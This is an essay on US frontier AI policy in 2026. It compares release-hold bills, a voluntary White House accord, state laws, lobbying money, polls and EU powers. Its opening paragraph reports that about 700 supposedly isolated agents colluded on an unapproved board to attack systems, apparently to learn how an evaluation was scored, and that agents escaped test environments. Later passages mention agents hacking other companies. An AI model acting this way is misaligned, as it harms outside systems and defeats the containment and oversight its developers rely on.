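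METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to Reuters, Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and into other systems.

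Holding back the model's release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a developer's own evaluation, though stronger containment of the test might have. The break-ins helped people who wanted to regulate AI, but they also shifted attention from release dates to what companies do with models internally.

New bills followed within days, though their sponsors must have drafted much of the text earlier. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced one on July 21, the day OpenAI took responsibility. His bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's parameters at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The minimum fine would be $100,000 a day, or about $3 million a month, which a large developer might be willing to pay to launch early.

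Two days later, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. This would allow the department to recall a system after something had started to go wrong.

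Congress advanced AI bills that summer but was not close to passing a law. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited the summer's incidents and urged senators to adopt binding standards and mandatory independent audits, but to leave states free to go further.

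### One day in September

On the morning of September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. The same day, a senator blocked a bill that would have made advance access to new models compulsory, and President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the companies that make them.

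The bill was Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, as cited in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the same account.

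Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, whereas the June order offers a voluntary period of "up to" 30 days. The 45-day minimum is slightly longer than the 43-day median for patching, but, as under the June order, the companies that write the vulnerable software might have to wait for the model too. Developers could shorten the delay by giving the board a nearly finished model and working on it during testing, but the board would then be testing a different version from the one the public received.

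Cruz objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also warned against legislating hastily and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Two weeks earlier, Warner had argued in a PBS News interview, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing that race.

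The race was one of Cruz's reasons, but it's hard to tell how much it mattered. He told the Senate that he was working on his own bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. If that was the draft reported two weeks earlier, Thune and Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were negotiating over a power to block models. They would have disagreed with Warner mainly over who should use that power and whether states should keep their own powers. That would count against the thesis that competition with China makes any mandated hold implausible.

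The failed request is also weak evidence of how a vote would have gone. Warner had brought up an unnumbered bill without a committee vote, just before senators left for the election campaign. Republicans were also divided. Hawley used a *Washington Post* essay that day to call for mandatory national security testing, while Thom Tillis of North Carolina told reporters he preferred to start with rules the industry could accept for itself, perhaps with some form of certification.

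### What the accord requires

While Warner was in the Senate, Trump had lunch with the heads of leading technology companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", now generally called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, which federal agencies must now use under another order Trump signed that day.)

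The accord's starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the lunch, said it provided for strong internal controls and both internal and external review. A reporter asked Trump why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he replied, according to Roll Call.

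On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the first auditors may have to work out what to check without them.

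An internal control here is a rule or barrier that stops staff or AI agents from doing something dangerous. A company might require two people to approve any test that runs without safeguards, and an auditor could check the records to see whether they did. Such checks address the July break-ins better than a release hold would, because they apply while a company is developing and testing its models.

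The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalty for missing a deadline and gives neither the auditors nor the government power over releases. If an auditor reported in February that a company's controls were poor, the company could still launch its next model in March. Officials could respond with the informal pressure they had used on OpenAI, or with another export-control letter, but the accord gives them no new legal power to do either. Developers outside the six companies haven't promised anything.

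The accord left an opening for Congress, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The president signed it even though Roll Call had reported two weeks earlier, in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), that he remained opposed to regulation. The steps he might agree to codify are audits and controls, and a law containing only those would still leave release dates to developers.

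### Five proposals compared

By early December, Congress had three bills that would let the government stop a model's release. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, and Amodei had published a separate outline. The proposals differ most in what officials would have to show before they could act.

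| Proposal | Who is behind it | Could the government stop a release? | On what showing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Yes | That the model is dangerous, without binding federal standards to judge it by |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Yes, by withholding approval | None; the developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Yes | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous, or, in an emergency, that it poses a serious and immediate danger |
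| Anthropic's leaked draft | The company | Only by going to court | That a catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's November outline | Anthropic's chief executive | Its main blocking power covers training | That the training is too risky |

**The FRONTIER Act** began with a bipartisan draft that Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published in June. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte introduced a version in July with Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer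 bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's later revision is tougher. Obernolte has not formally joined it, but the two are still talking.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Schiff introduced on December 3, is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. Independent organizations would verify a model, and the developer would need approval before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The comparison fits the GPT-5.6 preview, except that OpenAI could legally have refused, an option Schiff's bill would remove.

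**The SAFE AI Act** draft would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the developer's own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's models improve. Jacobs describes a separate emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, perhaps several generations of models later. (Warner has an unrelated bill of the same name on AI-made sexual images, described by the Office of Sen. Mark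 Warner (2026).)

**Anthropic's draft**, a confidential text that Politico published on October 16, sets a much higher bar for government action. The government could act only against imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The threshold would be 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and only the Commerce Department could stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The department would also have to convince a court, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

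The journalist Shakeel Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. The June shutdown of Fable 5 supports this, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick probably could not have persuaded a judge that evening that 50 deaths were imminent.

The court requirement still has advantages. Lutnick's order had a doubtful legal basis and might not have survived a lawsuit. A judge's order under a statute written for AI would be harder to get but probably easier to keep in force. It would also partly meet Cruz's demand for independent judges, which might matter in a Senate where one committee chairman can stop a bill. But the threshold may be too high, because evidence that a disaster is imminent may emerge only once attackers have the model.

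**Amodei's outline** in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is considerably tougher than the draft Anthropic leaked the month before. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs, and let the government block risky training. It also includes his proposed 60- to 90-day wait on research use. These measures cover development, so a finished model could reach customers during that wait. In June, Amodei had also asked for a power to block unsafe deployments, and the outline appears to add to that request. Because the outline comes from an essay, nobody has had to settle what officials would need to prove.

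David Sacks, who had helped stop Trump's first signing in May and was still advising him, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). That suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes rules for its industry, but it fits this plan less well than Anthropic's October draft, which would have protected the company from government orders, because the plan would let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs.

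### A hospital under each proposal

Suppose government testers find that a model due for release in three weeks can break into a records system used by 2,000 hospitals. The system's maker needs 60 days to write a patch and get it installed.

Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until the patch was in place, if the law let it consider other people's defenses. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could find the model unacceptably dangerous now and acceptable in two months, because the same model could do less harm once the hospitals had installed the patch. During the act's first 18 months, the secretary would have to rely on the emergency power, and the developer could argue that danger from an unreleased model isn't immediate.

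Officials could also use the FRONTIER Act to block the release, but without a federal standard, the two sides would have little basis for judging the danger. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have three weeks to convince a court that the launch would soon cause deaths or damage on a very large scale. Amodei's outside testers might well find the problem, but power over training would come too late to help.

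As their sponsors or Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three congressional bills set tests for how dangerous a model is, and none requires hospitals to have patched their systems before a model is released. A broad test could still support a hold tied to cyber readiness, because a hacking tool's danger depends on what remains open to attack. The 60-day case is easy, but if some devices will never be patched, the secretary would have to keep renewing the hold or accept the danger.

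### Chances of passage

Bills from the current Congress expire in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Congress, which Democrats will control, should be more receptive. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that the industry was already preparing for a Democratic Congress in October. The SAFE AI Act has the best claim to bipartisan support, but that claim rests on one Republican, Maloy, who stresses clear rules and room for states to set their own safeguards.

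Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A government power over model releases is therefore unlikely to become law in 2027 unless Trump accepts it or many Republicans vote against him. Either could happen. Trump signed the June order 12 days after rejecting nearly the same text. A serious attack could also change many votes quickly, and Senator Brian Schatz, a cosponsor of Warner's bill, said that the Senate should return from its election break if an AI catastrophe occurred.

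### The states

States passed the first binding American laws on frontier models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

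These laws would not let a state official delay a release. If a developer told California that its new model could shut down a power station, the state could publicize the risk or investigate whether the developer had followed the law, but the launch could go ahead. The laws may still cause some delay indirectly, because a company that has published a promise to finish certain tests before launch will find it awkward to skip them, and an auditor in Illinois may ask to see the results.

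States can also sue after an AI model causes damage. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A large judgment might make developers more careful with their next model, but a lawsuit takes years and can't delay the release of a model that is ready now.

The federal government has tried repeatedly to limit state AI laws, partly on the argument that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on such laws. Sen. Mark Warner's office recalled that defeat when the White House raised the idea again in March 2026. The race argument was not enough to win the support of even Republican senators in the 2025 vote. Senators could have opposed the moratorium simply to protect the powers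 of states, so the vote is not evidence that all 99 wanted strict AI rules.

After Congress refused to block state AI regulation by law, Trump tried to do so by executive order. The order, signed in December 2025, threatened to withhold federal funds from states. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium* (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy) describes the order and announces a bill to repeal it. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and the threat did not stop Illinois from adopting its law in July 2026.

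Members of Congress who want federal rules have since changed their position on overriding state laws too. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, including the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. None of the three bills on offer in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. This change makes it harder to win support from Cruz, who wants one national standard.

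California may go further. In November 2026, its government published recommendations for mandatory safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists them among several new proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns. None of these proposals is law yet, and according to the article, they don't make clear what evidence would justify a shutdown.

If California, for example, barred a model only for customers in the state, a hacker in Nevada could still use it to attack a hospital in Fresno. To prevent that, California would have to stop the developer from releasing the model anywhere. It could try, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all based there, but it would then be setting release dates for the whole country, and the companies and the White House would almost certainly challenge it in court.

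## Other explanations for the absence of a binding hold

No American law imposes a binding hold, which would delay a model's release until computer systems are ready for it. The thesis attributes this to the administration's turn toward acceleration in 2025 and to China's progress. If that is right, binding holds would have been more likely before 2025 than after, officials would cite China when they refuse one, and support for holds would grow when fear of China fades.

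### Does the record fit?

The timing doesn't fit the race explanation. The federal government had never held back a model before 2025, and Executive Order 14110 gave it no power to, so the 2025 shift can't have removed an existing hold. The only known mandated hold on a frontier model, the order against Anthropic, came almost 17 months after President Trump returned to office. This objection is weaker than it seems, because no earlier model could hack like Mythos Preview. Officials therefore had little reason to act before 2025, and there is no comparably dangerous model from that period to allow a fair comparison.

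Officials cite China as a reason to avoid a binding hold. When Trump canceled the May signing, he said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead, according to Tech Policy Press. But his dislike of regulation may have mattered more. David Sacks reportedly objected to the same draft for a reason unrelated to China, dismissing it as "just something doomers wanted" (doomers are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe).

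Fear of China persisted through 2026, but the apparent US lead shrank. CAISI's test put DeepSeek's April model about eight months behind, and in May Trump refused to sign even a voluntary review. By late June GLM-5.2 had cut the apparent gap to about six months, and officials were approving OpenAI's customers one by one. Several of the bills that would let the government block a release came after Kimi K3 alarmed Washington in July. Support for holds therefore rose as Chinese models got closer, the reverse of what the race explanation implies. Mythos Preview and the July break-ins frightened people, and that fear seems to have influenced officials more than the size of the lead did. The narrowing gap therefore probably didn't cause the rise in support.

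### California's veto in 2024

The best evidence from before 2025 comes from California. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which aimed to stop people from using the largest models to cause "critical harms", including cyberattacks (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to turn off models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, describes the required safeguards as mostly a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it.

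The bill's final text also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a kind of mandated hold, though developers would have been the first to judge the risk. The bill did not make release depend on whether hospitals or utilities had patched their systems.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, while Biden was still president and almost four months before DeepSeek released R1. In his veto message, Newsom noted that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security". The business lobby CalChamber thanked him and said the bill would have endangered California's place as the global hub of innovation.

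California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed binding rules before the federal government turned toward acceleration. Fear that California would lose its lead in AI already played a part, but Texas could have threatened that lead as easily as China. If the race explanation is widened to cover any competition for AI business, it no longer depends on China's progress. A year after the veto, while Washington was promoting acceleration, Newsom signed the milder law on frontier models that California has now, so a bill's requirements seem to have mattered more than its timing.

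### No clear legal power

The lack of a statute explains much of what officials did in 2026. Under its existing powers, Commerce could keep Fable 5 offline for weeks, but it would have struggled to defend a year-long hold in court.

However, this doesn't explain why no law exists. Officials lack the power because Congress hasn't granted it, and the race argument may be why. The administration could have asked for the power in the AI Action Plan, but it didn't. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, so its members will support new powers meant to keep technology from foreigners, but no bill that would also keep a model from Americans has got that far.

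### No finish line

A law that holds back a model until systems are ready has to define "ready". An obvious measure is the share of known flaws already patched. As of May 2026, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%.

Suppose a law held the model back until the patched share reached 90%, and maintainers patched 100 bugs a month while the model's early users reported 150 new ones. After *t* months, the patched share would be (75 + 100*t*) / (530 + 150*t*), which is 38% after three months and 55% after a year. It could never exceed two thirds (100/150), so the hold would never end. If the model were better at finding flaws, the limit would be even lower.

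Congress could count only flaws reported before a cutoff date, but attackers can also use flaws found later. If it counted hospitals instead of flaws, their unsupported devices would be a problem because they no longer get security fixes.

These technical problems would also make a hold harder to support politically. A drug company can run the trials that the FDA requires, but an AI developer can't patch a hospital's servers. It would have to wait for thousands of organizations that it doesn't control and that would lose little by being slow. The official who declared the country ready would get the blame for the next big attack, so the safer choice for that official would be to keep waiting. A sponsor who couldn't say how long the hold would last would also have trouble answering opponents who called it a ban.

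Biden's order, SB 1047, the drafts of the June order and the congressional bills came from people with very different views on regulation and China, yet none made release wait for patching. This suggests an obstacle other than the race. It's only an inference, because none of the sponsors seems to have publicly cited the lack of a measure as the reason.

Officials haven't tried very hard to develop a measure of defenders' abilities. The June order called for a test of models' hacking abilities but not a comparable test of defenders. Officials might have produced a rough measure in a few months if the president had asked for one.

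### Money on both sides

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Not all of it was meant to block bills, because the total includes money from companies and people who want more regulation.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. It began in August 2025 and runs super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the network's claim that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks campaign spending, lists $80.8 million for the network's main super PACs. An affiliated group that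 doesn't have to disclose its donors may account for part of the difference.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its advocacy group, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February and in July promised another $20 million. Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

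| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, with one national law | Stronger safeguards |
| Money raised, by its own count | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Some large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each | Anthropic, $40 million given or promised |
| Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

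Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier models, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, although the side favoring AI safeguards spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation.

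AI super PACs from both camps spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on one of those races was $4.8 million, which groups linked to Leading the Future spent on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

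Companies also pay lobbyists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million. Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, which supports regulation, so an advocate quoted by POGO was wrong to complain that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

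Money can also influence policy without winning elections. A member of Congress who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to pursue AI regulation, and that decision wouldn't appear in campaign records. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's donations to the incoming Trump administration bought it influence over policy. That may be true, but Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's order in their July 2024 platform, months before the inauguration. Sacks's phone call to Trump, which cost nothing, was the most effective known move against government review in 2026.

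### What the polls asked

The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

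*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten poll respondents rated keeping AI under human control an "extremely" or "very" important goal for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. So voters don't seem to be the ones insisting on a race with China. But respondents could rate every goal as important, so we can't tell from their answers which goals they would give up.

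Neither question was about delaying a release or defending hospitals from hackers. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to AI. He might think AI is moving too fast and still not care whether a model's release is delayed by 30 days.

When voters could vote on AI directly in November, they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But opposition to local data centers is mostly about the environment and quality of life, according to a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, and no ballot measure covered the release of models. Voters depend on politicians to act on releases. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, so neither party could count on much reward for passing a hold. Trump can also veto a bill, even though 67% disapprove of how he handles AI.

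The polls show that a law slowing AI could be popular, but they are poor evidence of demand for a hold tied to patching.

### Europe has the power

EU lawmakers have already granted the kind of power that Congress is debating. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models before release and restrict their access to the EU market. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

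There is no report that the Commission has restricted a model so far. The case that Euronews calls the rules' first enforcement test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other companies, not a coming release (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the act covers that conduct (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). That was more than four months after the July break-ins, and a leading American lab might finish two more models in that time. The powers are new, though, and the Commission might move faster if a dangerous model were about to launch.

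The Commission also has less reach than Washington, which can stop an American developer from releasing a model anywhere. A European ban would have the same weakness as a Californian one, since hackers elsewhere could still use the model to attack European hospitals. French companies that make hospital software couldn't use it to find flaws in their products before the hackers did.

Europe shows that a democracy can give officials power over releases, but it's weaker evidence that Congress could, because most of the companies that would lose sales are American. Even in Europe, lawmakers didn't make release depend on whether hospitals had patched their systems.

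### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported explanation for the absence of a binding hold tied to cyber readiness is that such a hold has no clear end point. This explanation applies before and after 2025, and in Europe as well as the United States. The lack of legal authority ranks second. It explains why officials relied on short orders and requests, but Europe has much of that authority and still has no readiness rule. The race explanation ranks third, and campaign money ranks last.

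If the question is why Congress hasn't authorized any hold at all, the race with China becomes the leading explanation, because Trump can veto a bill and has publicly given the American lead as his reason for resisting delay. The evidence that he resists delay is much stronger than the evidence that China is the reason. The absence of holds before 2025 doesn't rule this explanation out, since a policy adopted in 2025 could have prolonged that absence without having caused it.

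These explanations could all be true at once. The race argument gives Congress a reason not to grant the authority, and companies that want light regulation can make the same argument. The lack of a defined end point for a hold also strengthens the race argument, because an open-ended hold could use up the whole American lead.

If Chinese labs fell two years behind, Congress might pass one of the bills already before it, but none of them would delay a model's release until systems are patched. Even if NIST published a good measure of readiness, Trump would probably object to waiting for hospitals to meet it.
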